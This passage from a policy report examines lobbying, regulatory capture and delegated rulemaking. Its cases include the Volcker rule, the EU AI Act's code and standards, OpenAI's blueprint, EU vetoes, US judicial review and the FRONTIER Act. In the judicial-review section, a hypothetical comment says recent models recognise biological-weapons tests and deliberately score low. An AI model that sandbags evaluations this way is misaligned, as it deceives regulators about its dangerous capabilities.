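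Lobbying over the Volcker rule, part of the US Dodd-Frank Act, is unusually well documented. The rule stops banks from trading for their own profit and limits their investments in hedge funds. Congress left many of the definitions to the agencies. In *Don't "Screw Joe the Plummer"*, Kimberly Krawiec (2013) studied the roughly 8,000 letters that a council of regulators received in late 2010 and the meetings that five agencies logged before they proposed the rule in October 2011.

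| Group | Letters | Attendances at meetings |
|---|---|---|
| Banks, asset managers, insurers and benefit providers | 34 | 351 |
| Financial trade groups and lobbyists | 26 | 32 |
| Law firms acting for the industry | 0 | 35 |
| Public interest, research and labour groups | 14 | 19 |
| Members of Congress, academics and others | 19 | 12 |
| Private individuals | 7,831 | 0 |

The industry accounted for 93 per cent of the attendances. JPMorgan Chase alone had 27, nearly as many as everyone outside the industry combined. These figures count a group meeting once for each organisation present, which inflates the industry's total, but nearly all the public interest groups' meetings were group meetings too.

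Private individuals sent most of the letters, but 7,316 of these were versions of one form letter that campaign groups had organised. The other 515 averaged 86 words, mostly expressed anger at the banks, and offered almost no advice on how to define the banned trading. Trade groups' letters averaged about 4,000 words and contained legal arguments and often data. Public interest groups' letters were nearly as long, so the written record was less lopsided than the meetings. The industry sent about four times as many words as those groups, but had 22 times as many meeting attendances.

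Krawiec also found the industry more united than press reports had suggested. Hedge funds might have welcomed limits on the banks that competed with them, but they asked for a narrow rule because banks also invested in hedge funds. Regulators therefore heard few competing arguments from within the industry.

In this study, Krawiec measured who took part in the rulemaking and left the effect on the rule for later research. A reviewer for Jotwell goes further than the data by placing the study among a growing number that find notice and comment systematically biased towards regulated firms.

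The final rule of December 2013 does not fit a simple story of capture. Banks had wanted broad freedom to hedge, or make trades that offset the risk of other trades. In 2012 JPMorgan lost about $6 billion on trades it had described as hedges, and the agencies then required banks to tie each hedge to specific risks. In 2019 and 2020, under an administration that favoured deregulation, the agencies loosened the rule.

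Other researchers have measured whether comments change rules. Yackee and Yackee's *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006) examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 American rules from 1994 to 2001. Only business comments influenced the final rules, and their influence grew as business sent a larger share of the comments. Marissa Golden's 1998 study of 11 rules at three agencies found no bias towards business, although businesses sent most of the comments on many of the rules. The agencies listened mainly to commenters who already supported their proposals.

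Evidence that businesses influence rules does not prove capture. If a company shows that a required test gives false results, the agency should change the test, but a study that counts changes would treat this one as a win for business. Krawiec also cites findings that lobbying before an agency proposes a rule has more effect when interest groups agree with one another, and that interest groups have less influence on rules that Congress watches closely.

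### The code of practice

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI was drafted more openly than most technical rules. According to *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* (Nemitz and Oueslati, 2025), thirteen independent experts led the work, and nearly 1,000 people and organisations took part. Participants could comment in meetings or in writing within two weeks. Because the code was mainly for model providers, the European Commission also invited them to separate workshops with the experts.

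Critics thought this gave developers too much influence. The campaign groups Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl said technology companies had "structural advantages" (Kroet (2025), in *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*). Nemitz and Oueslati complained that the Commission gave a few leading American companies privileged access near the end of the process. The two groups also alleged that consultancies supporting the drafting had conflicts of interest, and took the matter to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions (Kroet (2025), in *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*).

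The drafts changed in ways some developers wanted. Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*. In the third draft, of March 2025, the experts moved large-scale illegal discrimination from the list of risks that every signatory must assess to an optional list. Reporters Without Borders then left the process, complaining that the draft had no concrete provision to protect access to reliable information (Eunews).

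Lobbying could explain the change on discrimination, but the experts could also have reached the same result by reading the Act closely. The Act defines systemic risk as a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, and a small model can discriminate just as badly as a large one.

Other evidence counts against capture. Dawn reported that EU officials denied industry pressure had weakened the code, though they would be expected to deny it. The Commission's actions are stronger evidence. It refused at the time to delay enforcement of the Act despite pressure from business, according to IAPP's *European Commission receives final version of general purpose AI code of practice*, and the duties for general-purpose models began on schedule. Meta refused to sign the final code. Meyers, as described earlier, thought civil society had too much say in drafting it.

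A dispute over energy reporting may offer a clearer case, because critics can compare the code with the statute. The Act requires developers to keep information on a model's energy use up to date. A Member of the European Parliament complained that the code exempts them in some circumstances, and the Ombudsman opened an inquiry in February 2026 (Digital Policy Alert's *European Ombudswoman opened inquiry into possible discrepancies between guidelines on AI Act*). The Ombudsman asked the Commission to explain the apparent mismatch (European Ombudsman's *Ombudswoman asks Commission for clarity on guidelines assisting AI Act implementation*). If the code does excuse companies from a duty in the Act, that would largely meet the second test, though critics would still have to show that companies brought about the exemption.

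### The standards committee and the threshold

Outsiders know less about who writes the harmonised standards for high-risk AI. The committee responsible, JTC 21, does not publish its membership, and its parent bodies' code of conduct forbids participants from revealing one another's identities. For *Bias baked in* (2025), Corporate Europe Observatory therefore searched LinkedIn and other sites, and found 143 people who said they were involved. Companies employed 54 of them and consultancies another 24, together 55 per cent. Another 16 per cent worked in academia and think tanks, and 9 per cent in civil society. People who advertise their committee work may not be typical of the members, but the Commission accepted that industry had a majority. It said that highly technical standards need industry's knowledge, and that civil society was better represented than in other product safety work.

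Large companies have advantages beyond their numbers. A multinational can join the national standards body of every country where it has a branch. One expert recalled hearing people from seven countries make much the same point in a meeting, then realising that they all had the same line manager. Companies with an internal AI policy can also offer it as the first draft of a standard, and a standard close to that policy costs them less to follow.

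The European Commission told the Ombudsman in February 2026 that seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee. They explain the Act to the experts but do not help draft the standards. The Commission reviews each finished standard, which should catch any that plainly contradict the Act. This review is less useful where the Act requires only that the remaining risk be "acceptable", because the committee can then choose a lax standard that is arguably still lawful.

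Lobbying over the compute threshold has not produced capture so far. Bertuzzi reported that France and Germany wanted the threshold increased, but they have not obtained that increase. Delay can also help an industry, because developers of efficient models below 10^25 FLOP escape the duties, but calling that capture would require evidence that those developers caused the delay.

### OpenAI's blueprint

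The national statute that OpenAI proposed in June 2026 would leave much of the technical detail to CAISI. Under OpenAI's blueprint, the centre would:

- evaluate the most capable models before release and recommend safeguards;
- write standards for outside assessments and certify the assessors;
- develop ways to measure recursive self-improvement, in which AI speeds up the development of AI, together with developers, academics and other governments.

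CAISI could not block a release. If it failed to finish an evaluation by the statutory deadline, even because it lacked staff or computers, the developer could release the model without penalty.

In an analysis of the blueprint for the Institute for Security and Technology, Fatima Faisal Khan concluded that companies would have their most lasting influence through the measurements. Whoever defines the benchmark for self-improvement decides in practice what counts as dangerous. CAISI would be the formal author, but it would work with the developers and rely partly on their data. Khan accepts that CAISI needs their expertise, and recommends published methods, independent validation and final control by CAISI. The blueprint does not provide for notice and comment when CAISI revises binding requirements. It would bring in AI specialists for temporary government service, but has no provision for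 keeping them out of decisions that affect their former employers.

Khan also questions the need for private assessors. With only about five frontier developers, government staff could do the assessments, which would avoid the conflict of interest that arises when a company pays its own assessor. Khan worries about the deadline too, because the evaluations would bind developers least when CAISI was busiest. A limited extension would give CAISI more time without letting it hold up a model indefinitely.

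OpenAI is using its plan to try to influence the law, which is not the same as capturing it. Parts of the plan would burden OpenAI itself, including compulsory evaluations, yearly audits and liability for severe harm. The government has also not adopted the plan wholesale. OpenAI wanted a civilian body to oversee frontier safety, but the White House put the National Security Agency in charge of evaluating the risks, according to SiliconANGLE's *In policy paper, OpenAI diverges from White House on AI safety* (2026). The FRONTIER Act, introduced in July, would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a dangerous model.

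Frontier developers are also less united than the banks were over the Volcker rule. Eight days after OpenAI's plan, Anthropic proposed tests that would let the government block or reverse a release. Officials who hear both companies will at least learn where they disagree. Officials will need other advice where the companies' interests coincide, such as in keeping compliance costs low.

### Agencies and legislatures compared

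The risk of capture counts against delegation only if agencies are easier to capture than legislatures. Legislators hear from a wider range of people and have to face voters. But unlike agency officials, they need money for their campaigns, and no court will strike down a statute because they ignored the evidence against it.

In finance, Dodd-Frank made banks move some of their riskier derivatives out of the units that held insured deposits. In 2013 the *New York Times* reported that Citigroup's suggestions appeared in more than 70 of the 85 lines of a House bill to repeal most of that requirement. Congress passed nearly the same text in December 2014 as part of a large spending bill. Companies can also lobby legislators to influence an agency. Demos' *Wall Street's Backlash Against Reform* describes a 90-minute meeting at which asset managers complained about the Volcker rule to three Democratic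 members of Congress. The managers' leader found the members "really receptive", though one pushed back.

Companies have lobbied just as hard over AI statutes. Corporate Europe Observatory says industry influence severely weakened the AI Act, and it counts the provision that lets most providers of high-risk systems assess their own compliance as one of industry's victories. In 2023 *Time* reported that OpenAI had privately urged EU officials not to treat its general-purpose models as high-risk in themselves, and the final Act did not. In California, OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047 before the governor vetoed it, and legislators cut a rulemaking power from its successor, SB 53. Leading the Future, a political fund, started in 2025 with more than $100 million to spend on elections. Its backers include the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman.

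Existing statutes are also vulnerable to lobbying. In November 2025, Euronews reported that the Ombudsman had found maladministration in how the Commission reopened laws on sustainability, agriculture and migration after outside lobbying.

The delegation model can take account of this. It earlier treated the legislature's aims as the right ones. Suppose instead that lobbying moves the legislature a distance *a* from the public interest and the agency a distance *b*. If monitoring costs nothing, delegation is better when

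b² + e² < a² + s²

where *e* and *s* are still the typical errors of the agency and the legislature. In the earlier example, *s* was one power of ten and *e* was half a power. If the legislature is free of bias, the agency can aim up to 0.87 powers of ten too high before delegation does more harm than good. If lobbying makes the legislature aim half a power too high, the agency's limit rises to a full power.

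Nobody has measured *a* and *b* for AI, and the cases above are too few and too varied to show which is usually larger. The cases do suggest that obscurity matters more than which body writes the rule. Congress passed Citigroup's text inside a spending bill that few people read closely, while agencies tightened the Volcker rule's hedging provisions after a well-known scandal. A routine change to a compute threshold would probably attract little attention in Congress or at an agency, but an agency would usually have to publish its reasons.

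### Remedies

Governments have tried funding groups to represent people who are underrepresented in rulemaking. From 2017 to 2020, the EU set aside up to €6 million for two groups, Finance Watch and Better Finance, to represent consumers and other users of financial services. That was up to about €1.5 million a year, compared with the more than €120 million a year that Corporate Europe Observatory estimated in 2014 the financial industry spent on lobbying in Brussels. The money let the groups take part in debates they might otherwise have missed, but it is hard to find a rule that would have been different without it.

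The EU also subsidises consumer and trade union bodies that monitor technical standards. For AI, JTC 21's inclusiveness task group reviews ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), which tells outsiders what the committees are doing and went to more than 250 people. The newsletter is cheap and probably useful, but readers still need time and money to attend meetings.

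Publishing records of meetings can reveal an imbalance but does not necessarily correct it. Krawiec could count the Volcker meetings only because agencies had begun to publish their Dodd-Frank contacts, and the industry still dominated those meetings. Some logs recorded little more than the fact that the parties had discussed the Volcker rule. Journalists and legislators can at least use such records to question an agency, but they cannot do the same with JTC 21. In April 2026 the European Ombudsman's *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability* said that public access to the committee's agendas, minutes and membership remained an important unresolved issue.

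Cooling-off periods restrict officials who leave to work for companies they used to regulate, but their effect depends largely on how strictly the agency applies them. In 2020 the European Ombudsman found that the European Banking Authority should have stopped its executive director from becoming head of a financial lobby group. In a later case, a manager with more than 20 years in the European Commission's competition department joined a multinational to handle competition and regulatory matters. The Ombudsman found no maladministration in how the Commission had dealt with the conflict of interest.

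The evidence that such moves weaken enforcement is mixed. Ed deHaan and colleagues (2015) traced the careers of 284 lawyers who worked on 336 civil cases for the Securities and Exchange Commission. The prospect of a private job generally seemed to make the lawyers tougher, perhaps because they wanted to show their skill, although some lawyers in Washington appeared to go easier on defendants. A long ban on such moves could also deter the specialists an AI agency most needs, since many of them work at the companies it would regulate and would expect to return. The agency would lose less expertise if it instead barred officials from decisions about a recent or likely future employer, but there are so few frontier developers that some officials might have little left to work on.

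## Accountability: who can stop or change a delegated rule

Officials who write secondary rules do not have to win elections, so legislators who delegate usually keep some way to stop a rule they dislike. In the EU, the Parliament or the Council can block a delegated act or revoke the power to adopt it. In the United States, courts do more of the blocking. Both systems are better at stopping a bad rule than at getting an agency to write a missing one.

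### What EU legislators keep

Article 290 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union lets a law delegate only "non-essential elements" to the Commission, and the law must define the objectives, content, scope and duration of the power. The treaty does not define "essential", but the Court of Justice gave some guidance in 2012, in a case about rules that let border guards stop ships at sea, search them and arrest people on board. The court annulled the rules because granting such powers required political choices and could seriously affect fundamental rights, so the decision belonged to the legislature. The Parliament had brought the case after failing to veto the rules. More members voted to block them than to keep them, but a veto needed an absolute majority.

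Technical rules can raise the same problem. In 2016 the Commission introduced road tests for diesel cars and temporarily let new models emit up to 2.1 times the nitrogen oxide limit set in primary law during those tests. An attempt in the Parliament to block the change failed by 323 votes to 317. Paris, Brussels and Madrid then sued, and in 2018 the EU's General Court ruled that the Commission had in effect changed an essential element of that law. The Court of Justice overturned the ruling in 2022 because the cities had no right to bring the case.

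The Commission could change the AI Act's compute threshold in a similar way. If it stopped counting the computation used for reinforcement learning, more models would fall below 10^25 FLOP without any change to the number. Changing the number itself is legally safer, because Article 51 expressly allows it. But a threshold of 10^30 FLOP, which would exempt every existing model, might exceed the Commission's power, which only covers amendments to non-essential elements of the Act.

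Under Article 97 of the EU AI Act, most of the Commission's delegated powers run for five years from 1 August 2024. The Commission must report on their use at least nine months before the period ends, or by about November 2028. The powers then renew automatically for another five years unless the Parliament or the Council opposes this at least three months before the end. Either institution can also revoke a power at any time, normally with effect from the day after the decision is published, or object to a single delegated act within three months, extendable to six.

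Revoking a power does not cancel the delegated acts already in force. Suppose the Commission raised the threshold to 10^26 FLOP and nobody objected in time. If the Parliament later revoked the power, the higher threshold would stay in force, and the Commission could no longer lower it. To restore the old threshold, legislators would have to either pass a new law or persuade the Commission to reverse its decision before they revoked the power.

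Neither the European Parliament nor the Council can veto an implementing act, such as the one on AI model evaluations. Under the Parliament's Rule 115, members can ask the Commission to withdraw or amend a draft that exceeds the Commission's powers. The Parliament passed 50 resolutions between 2019 and 2024 stating that implementing acts exceeded those powers, but the Commission was free to ignore them.

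### How often objections succeed

By its own count, the European Parliament received 1,713 delegated acts between the Lisbon Treaty and May 2024 and blocked 16, just under 1 per cent. In the last five of those years, another 15 motions to object failed in the full chamber. The Council has used its veto even less. In *Overriding the European Commission's rulemaking*, Kaeding (2017) counted 545 delegated acts up to April 2017, of which the Parliament had blocked six and the Council two.

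One of the six set standards for the short documents that explain retail investment products to customers. In September 2016 the Parliament rejected the standards by 602 votes to 4 over their optimistic performance forecasts. The underlying law was due to apply at the end of that year, but firms could not produce the documents without standards, so legislators passed another law to postpone it by a year, to January 2018. The veto led the Commission to adopt a revised version with a harsher forecast in March 2017.

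A more controversial case came in 2022, when the Commission decided by delegated act that some gas and nuclear projects could count as environmentally sustainable investments. Legislators had left that question open in the 2020 law defining such investments. Two parliamentary committees voted to object, but on 6 July the objection won only 278 of the 353 votes it needed in the full Parliament, with 328 against. The rules applied from January 2023, and in September 2025 the General Court rejected a challenge from Austria, finding that the Commission had stayed within its powers.

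On those numbers, the Parliament would probably have approved the same text as an ordinary law, though members could have amended it first. The difference between the two procedures was greater in the Council. An ordinary law normally needs the support of at least 15 member states with 65 per cent of the EU's population. To block a delegated act, opponents need at least 20 states with the same share of the population. Abstentions therefore make it harder to pass an ordinary law and harder to block a delegated act.

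Absent members also help the Commission, because the Parliament's veto requires a majority of all its members. Two public databases, Parltrack's *Definition of ‘engineered nanomaterials’* (2024) and HowTheyVote.eu's *Objection pursuant to Rule 114(3)* (2026), record how members have voted on other objections:

| Subject of the delegated act | Year | Votes to object | Votes against objecting | Result | Source |
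|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fisheries subsidies | 2022 | 368 | 297 | Blocked | Parltrack |
| Definition of nanomaterials in food | 2024 | 388 | 188 | Blocked | Parltrack |
| Countries with a high risk of money laundering | 2025 | 264 | 369 | Not blocked | HowTheyVote.eu |
| Low-carbon fuels | 2025 | 175 | 374 | Not blocked | HowTheyVote.eu |
| Simpler reporting on sustainable activities | 2025 | 230 | 402 | Not blocked | HowTheyVote.eu |
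| Biofuels made from soy and palm oil | 2026 | 388 | 248 | Blocked | HowTheyVote.eu |

Members can argue about a technical threshold when enough of them care. In the nanomaterials case, the Commission wanted to count a substance as a nanomaterial only if at least half its particles were small enough. According to Parltrack, members preferred a lower threshold, and the EU's food safety authority had suggested considering one such as 10 per cent.

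In the biofuels dispute, the European Parliament's *Introducing a trajectory to gradually decrease the contribution of high indirect land-use* (2026) explains that the Commission classed soy as a high risk for deforestation after changing the first year of its data from 2008 to 2014. With data starting in 2008, 8 per cent of soy's expansion had been onto land rich in stored carbon, below the limit of 10 per cent. Members accepted the act's restrictions on palm oil, but they could not amend the act, so their objection to the soy classification had to block those restrictions too. Of the members who voted, 159 of 173 from the centre-right European People's Party supported the objection, and 94 of 123 Socialists and Democrats opposed it.

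### Consent or weak scrutiny

Rare vetoes could mean that members are content with the Commission's rules, or that the threat of a veto makes the Commission change its drafts in advance. Kaeding favours the second explanation, arguing that the Commission will make concessions to avoid open conflict with the Parliament. In two earlier disputes under an older procedure with a similar veto, over animal testing and children's seat belts on aircraft, committees withdrew their objections after the Commission promised changes. Most such bargaining is private, so nobody knows how common it is.

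Scrutiny may well be weak too, because delegated acts are technical, deadlines are short, and members have few staff. The Parliament received about 180 acts a year between 2019 and 2024. If finance accounted for 31 per cent of these, as it did in Kaeding's earlier data, the economic affairs committee had about 56 a year to check. When Kaeding wrote, the committee publicly discussed one or two acts about once a month. At that rate, it would not have discussed most of the 56 in public. Members rely on companies and campaign groups to alert them to problems, which gives well-funded lobbies another chance to influence the rules.

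Members sometimes also give up part of the objection period. From 2019 to 2024, the European Parliament used an early procedure 36 times to confirm that it would not object to a delegated act. According to a Parliament record, a committee can recommend not objecting, and the full Parliament then counts as having agreed unless a political group or enough members object within 24 hours. This is useful for urgent rules, but a day without objections is weak evidence that 700 members have considered a rule and approve of it. In March 2026, the Parliament asked for clear deadlines and enough time for "meaningful and effective scrutiny".

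The veto is therefore a reasonable safeguard against a rule that provokes organised opposition, but much less reliable against one that harms the public in a way few people notice. Even to judge a change to a single number, such as a compute threshold, members would need independent advice on which models the change would exempt and what those models could do.

### Limits on EU agencies

EU law also limits how much discretion legislators can give to bodies outside the main institutions. This limit comes from *Meroni*, a 1958 case about a scheme that subsidised imported scrap metal for steelmakers. The European Coal and Steel Community's executive had let private bodies run the scheme and calculate what each company owed. An Italian steel company challenged its bill and won. The Court of Justice held that the executive could delegate "clearly defined executive powers" if a court could check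 their use against objective criteria, but could not delegate the discretion to make economic policy.

The Court relaxed this doctrine somewhat in 2014. In case C-270/12, Britain argued that ESMA had too much discretion in restricting short selling, in which investors sell borrowed shares and hope to buy them back at a lower price. The Court disagreed because ESMA could intervene only if a threat to financial markets or stability had cross-border effects and national regulators had not dealt with it adequately. ESMA also had to consult other authorities, and its measures were temporary.

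*Meroni* does not limit the AI Office in the same way, because the Office is part of the Commission, but it would matter if the EU created an independent AI agency. Legislators could probably let that agency suspend a dangerous model for three months under conditions as precise as ESMA's. An open-ended power to decide how much catastrophic risk is acceptable would be much harder to defend in court. It would be safer to follow the financial model, in which the agency drafts a threshold and the Commission adopts it, though this would add a step to every revision.

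### A testing rule in an American court

The US Congress cannot adopt a veto like the EU's. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court ruled that one house acting alone could not cancel an executive decision, because Congress can change people's legal rights only by passing legislation and presenting it to the president. People who oppose a US rule therefore usually challenge it in court.

Suppose Congress passes a statute that, like the FRONTIER Act, lets an official write minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks. The official then issues a rule requiring each developer to run a particular set of biological weapons tests on every new model. If a model scores above a limit, the developer must get approval before releasing it. A developer then sues to challenge the rule.

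The developer might first argue that Congress gave away its lawmaking power. Since 1928 the Supreme Court has required a statute to give an agency an "intelligible principle" to follow. This test is easy to pass. The Court has struck down statutes under it only in 1935, and has accepted instructions as broad as regulating in the public interest. In June 2025, in *FCC v. Consumers' Research*, the Court applied the test and voted six to three to uphold a fund that subsidises phone and internet services. Congress had told the regulator to collect "sufficient" money, which the Court read as setting both a minimum and a maximum.

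An AI statute would probably pass the Court's test if it named the harm to prevent and the factors to weigh, such as the likelihood of a mass-casualty attack and the cost of the tests. In the same case, the Court allowed a private company to help calculate the payments into the fund because the regulator made the final decision. If private verifiers chose the biological tests, the statute should likewise let the official reject their choice.

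The developer would have a better chance under the major questions doctrine. Caputo (2025) explains in *(When) Should We Delegate AI Governance to AIs* that the doctrine requires Congress to be extremely explicit when it delegates questions of major importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court applied it to a plan to move electricity generation away from coal. The Environmental Protection Agency had based the plan on its power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" for power plants, but the Court found that those words did not clearly authorise such a large change to the industry.

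A court might accept the testing requirement but reject the approval requirement, since a power to set requirements for safety "frameworks" does not obviously include a power to stop a company from selling its main product. Congress could prevent this argument by writing that the official "may prohibit the release of a model until the developer meets these requirements". Mark and Scher also conclude that Congress would need to pass a new law to give agencies this kind of authority.

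Judges who reject the major questions doctrine may still read a vague power narrowly. In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that a 1977 law letting the president "regulate" imports in an emergency did not authorise tariffs. Three of the six justices in the majority relied on the doctrine, and the other three reached the same result through ordinary statutory interpretation.

The next dispute could be over whether the developer's fine-tuned version of an existing model is a "new model" that needs testing, as the official claims. Under a 1984 precedent, *Chevron*, courts had to accept an agency's reasonable reading of an ambiguous statute. The Supreme Court overruled *Chevron* in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), so judges now decide for themselves what a statute means. They may find the agency's view persuasive but do not have to follow it.

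Under *Loper Bright*, Congress can still give an agency flexibility by expressly letting it define a statutory term. Courts then check whether the agency has stayed within that power and reasoned properly. If Congress wrote "a new model, as the Under Secretary defines that term by rule", the official could update the definition as training methods changed. But the more terms a statute leaves to the official, the closer it comes to the skeleton bills that British parliamentarians criticise.

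Even a rule that the statute clearly allows must not be "arbitrary and capricious". A court asks whether the agency considered the evidence and the obvious alternatives, answered significant comments and gave reasons that support its decision. If a researcher had commented that recent models recognise the biological tests and deliberately score low, and the official ignored the comment, a court could send the rule back to the agency. In *Ohio v. EPA* (2024), the Supreme Court paused a plan to reduce smog because the agency probably hadn't explained whether the plan would still make sense if some states dropped out.

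Caputo points out that judges can check whether an agency gave reasons and considered the whole record without knowing whether its decision was correct. This makes the review suitable for a subject as technical as AI. Courts also tend to defer to an agency's scientific predictions, so the official could act on incomplete evidence but would have to explain why the chosen tests were still worth requiring. A statute could help by explicitly allowing the official to act on the best evidence available.

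Judicial review protects safety rules as well as developers, because an agency has to justify repealing a rule. In 1983 the Supreme Court overturned the Reagan administration's repeal of a requirement for airbags or automatic seat belts in cars. The agency had concluded that the automatic belts might do little good, but had not considered requiring airbags alone. An official who dropped the biological tests because models could recognise them as tests might similarly have to explain why better tests would not work.

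Congress can also overturn the rule itself under the Congressional Review Act of 1996. Both houses must pass a resolution, which senators cannot filibuster, and the president must sign it or Congress must override a veto. Presidents rarely agree to cancel their own officials' rules. Congress used the Act to overturn 20 rules from 1996 to 2024, nearly all of them soon after a change of president, and used it repeatedly in 2025.

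After Congress disapproves a rule, the agency may not issue another that is "substantially the same" unless a later law allows it. This could be a serious problem for rules that need frequent updates. If Congress rejected the biological tests because one of them was too intrusive, the official might not know how different a replacement had to be. Congress could state in the AI statute that the agency may issue a new version that corrects the fault.

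### When the executive does nothing

These controls are much less useful when an executive leaves a power unused. The Parliament cannot object to a delegated act that the Commission has not adopted, and revoking the power would only make an update less likely. The problem goes well beyond the 115 financial mandates that the Commission shelved. The European Commission (2026) says that in 2025 it reviewed all the delegated and implementing acts due in 2026 and "deprioritised 30% of them". Some of those acts may have been unnecessary, but legislators had thought the powers worth including.

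Under Article 265 of the treaty, EU governments and institutions can sue the Commission for failing to act. A 2012 law gave the Commission until 13 December 2013 to adopt scientific criteria for identifying chemicals that disrupt hormones. The Commission missed the deadline and said it needed to assess the impact first. Sweden sued with the support of the Parliament, the Council and several other countries, and in December 2015 the General Court ruled that the Commission had broken the law. The Commission adopted the criteria in September 2017, and they applied from June 2018, four and a half years after the deadline.

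Sweden had a strong case because the law set a deadline. The AI Act's duty to update the compute threshold has no deadline and applies only "when necessary", so a government that sued over the unrevised threshold would have to prove that an update was necessary. It would also be asking judges to overrule the Commission on a technical question. Private parties, such as companies and campaign groups, generally cannot sue over the Commission's failure to adopt general rules.

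The Parliament and the Council could instead change the threshold themselves, but normally only the Commission can propose an EU law. They can request a proposal, but the Commission can refuse if it gives reasons. If the Commission neither updates the threshold nor proposes a law, they have few options besides applying political pressure or waiting for a bill they can amend.

American courts can order an agency to take action that it has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court has limited this power to specific steps that the law requires, so a general duty to keep AI safe would not be enough. A duty to review the biological tests by 1 March each year would be much easier to enforce. Without a fixed date, judges weigh the reasons for a delay against the harm it causes, and they often give a busy agency more time. People can also petition an agency for a new rule and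 challenge a refusal, but courts usually defer to the agency's choice of priorities.

Congress can try to overturn an agency's decision to delay or withdraw a rule if that decision takes a form that counts as a rule. If the agency simply does nothing, Congress has no rule to disapprove. In November 2025 Democratic senators tried to cancel a delay to pollution standards for oil and gas sites, but the Senate voted 51 to 46 against considering their resolution, according to Bloomberg Government's *Senate GOP Rebuffs Plan to Axe Trump Delay of Emission Standards* (2025). In May 2026 the Senate rejected, 53 to 47, a similar attempt to reverse the withdrawal of guidance on bank overdrafts, according to ARLnow's *S.J.Res. 130* (2026).

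One rule under the Dodd-Frank Act went through most of these controls. Congress told the Securities and Exchange Commission to write a rule by April 2011 requiring oil and mining companies to disclose their payments to governments. The agency issued one in August 2012, after the charity Oxfam sued over the delay. A court struck it down the next year because the agency had misread the statute and failed to justify part of its decision. Oxfam sued again, and in 2015 a judge ordered the agency to set a timetable. It finished a second rule in June 2016. Congress and President Trump cancelled that rule eight months later, but the statute still required the agency to write one. The third version could not be substantially the same as the second, and the agency adopted a weaker rule in December 2020, almost ten years after the deadline.

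## How updating powers are written and how they could work faster

An agency's freedom to delay depends partly on how legislators word its power to update rules: who may use it, by what date, and whether it can make a rule stricter as well as looser. California, New York and South Korea have worded these powers very differently, and the FRONTIER Act would differ from all three.

### California, New York and South Korea

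An early version of California's SB 53 would have let the state's Attorney General change by regulation which developers the law covers, but legislators removed that power. California's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.14* instead requires the Department of Technology to send them recommendations every year, starting by 1 January 2027, on the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer". The department does not have to advise on whether the safety duties are out of date.

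The department must consider whether a developer could tell before training if the law would apply, how simple the test is, and whether outsiders could check the answer. A compute threshold lets developers tell in advance, but outsiders would struggle to check it because developers rarely publish how much computation they used for training. The department must also align its advice with any federal definition that fits the law's purposes.

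California statutes normally take effect on the 1 January after they pass. If a new training method made the threshold obsolete in mid-January 2027, the department might not recommend a change until January 2028. Even if legislators accepted the advice at once, the new figure would not apply until January 2029, a lag of two years. They could shorten the lag by acting before the department does, or by passing an urgency bill, which takes effect immediately but needs a two-thirds vote in both houses.

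The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* takes effect on 1 January 2027 and creates an office within the state's financial regulator. The office may "adopt rules and regulations to implement the provisions of this article as needed". It may also "consider additional reporting or publication requirements" that would help safety and transparency, such as requiring more information after an incident.

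A power to "consider" requirements may not include a power to impose them. The office could rely on the broader first sentence, but New York's highest court has limited agencies that use general wording to make policy. In *Boreali v. Axelrod* (1987), it struck down a state council's restrictions on indoor smoking, partly because the council had weighed health against business interests without guidance from legislators. In 2014, it rejected New York City's limit on the size of sugary drinks for similar reasons. A rule requiring one more document after an incident would probably survive a court challenge, but one requiring a particular biological weapons test would be riskier, because the Act mostly concerns what developers disclose and whether they follow their own frameworks.

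The office cannot change who is covered. The Act itself sets the compute threshold at 10^26 operations and applies the fullest duties to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue. From January 2028 the office must publish an annual report, which can recommend changes to the Act.

The office has a better-designed power over incident reports. It may let developers follow a federal reporting rule instead of New York's if the federal rule is roughly as strict or stricter. If the federal rule later becomes too weak, the office must withdraw that permission.

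South Korea leaves more to the executive. Its AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, requires developers to identify, assess and reduce risks if they train a system with more computation than a presidential decree specifies. The decree sets the threshold at 10^26 FLOP and adds conditions about how advanced and risky the system is. The science ministry issues a notice on how developers should carry out these duties.

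The South Korean government can raise or lower the figure by decree, without a new Act. It normally gives the public at least 40 days' notice and then needs the cabinet's approval. The National Assembly can object that a decree departs from the Act, but it cannot veto the decree. The first decree took effect about 13 months after the Assembly passed the Act. Later changes to a single number should take much less time.

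| Law or bill | Who can change the compute threshold | Who can change the safety duties |
|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | The legislature | The legislature |
| New York's RAISE Act | The legislature | Mainly the legislature; the office can write implementing rules |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | The president, by decree | The National Assembly; the ministry specifies how to comply |
| EU AI Act | The Commission, up or down | Mainly the legislature; codes and standards supply detail |
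| FRONTIER Act | An Under Secretary, upwards only | An Under Secretary, within the statute |

### The FRONTIER Act's rulemaking clauses

The FRONTIER Act would give an American official the broadest of these powers over safety duties, but it is still a bill. According to *Dem lawmaker hopes to add AI containment language to FRONTIER Act* (Kelley, 2026), in August 2026 co-sponsor Suhas Subramanyam wanted a committee to debate and amend it in September. He also wanted to add provisions on containing AI models, after an incident involving OpenAI and the AI platform Hugging Face.

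On 19 November, Lori Trahan released the summary of her updated version and three other members published a rival plan, described in the Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). If the FRONTIER Act has not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it and could then correct several problems in the July text.

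#### Three rules in 180 days

The July bill, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, requires notice and comment for every regulation. The Under Secretary would have 180 days from enactment to issue three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for developers' safety frameworks;
- licensing and oversight of the private verifiers;
- criteria for deciding when a change to a model or a framework is large enough to trigger further duties.

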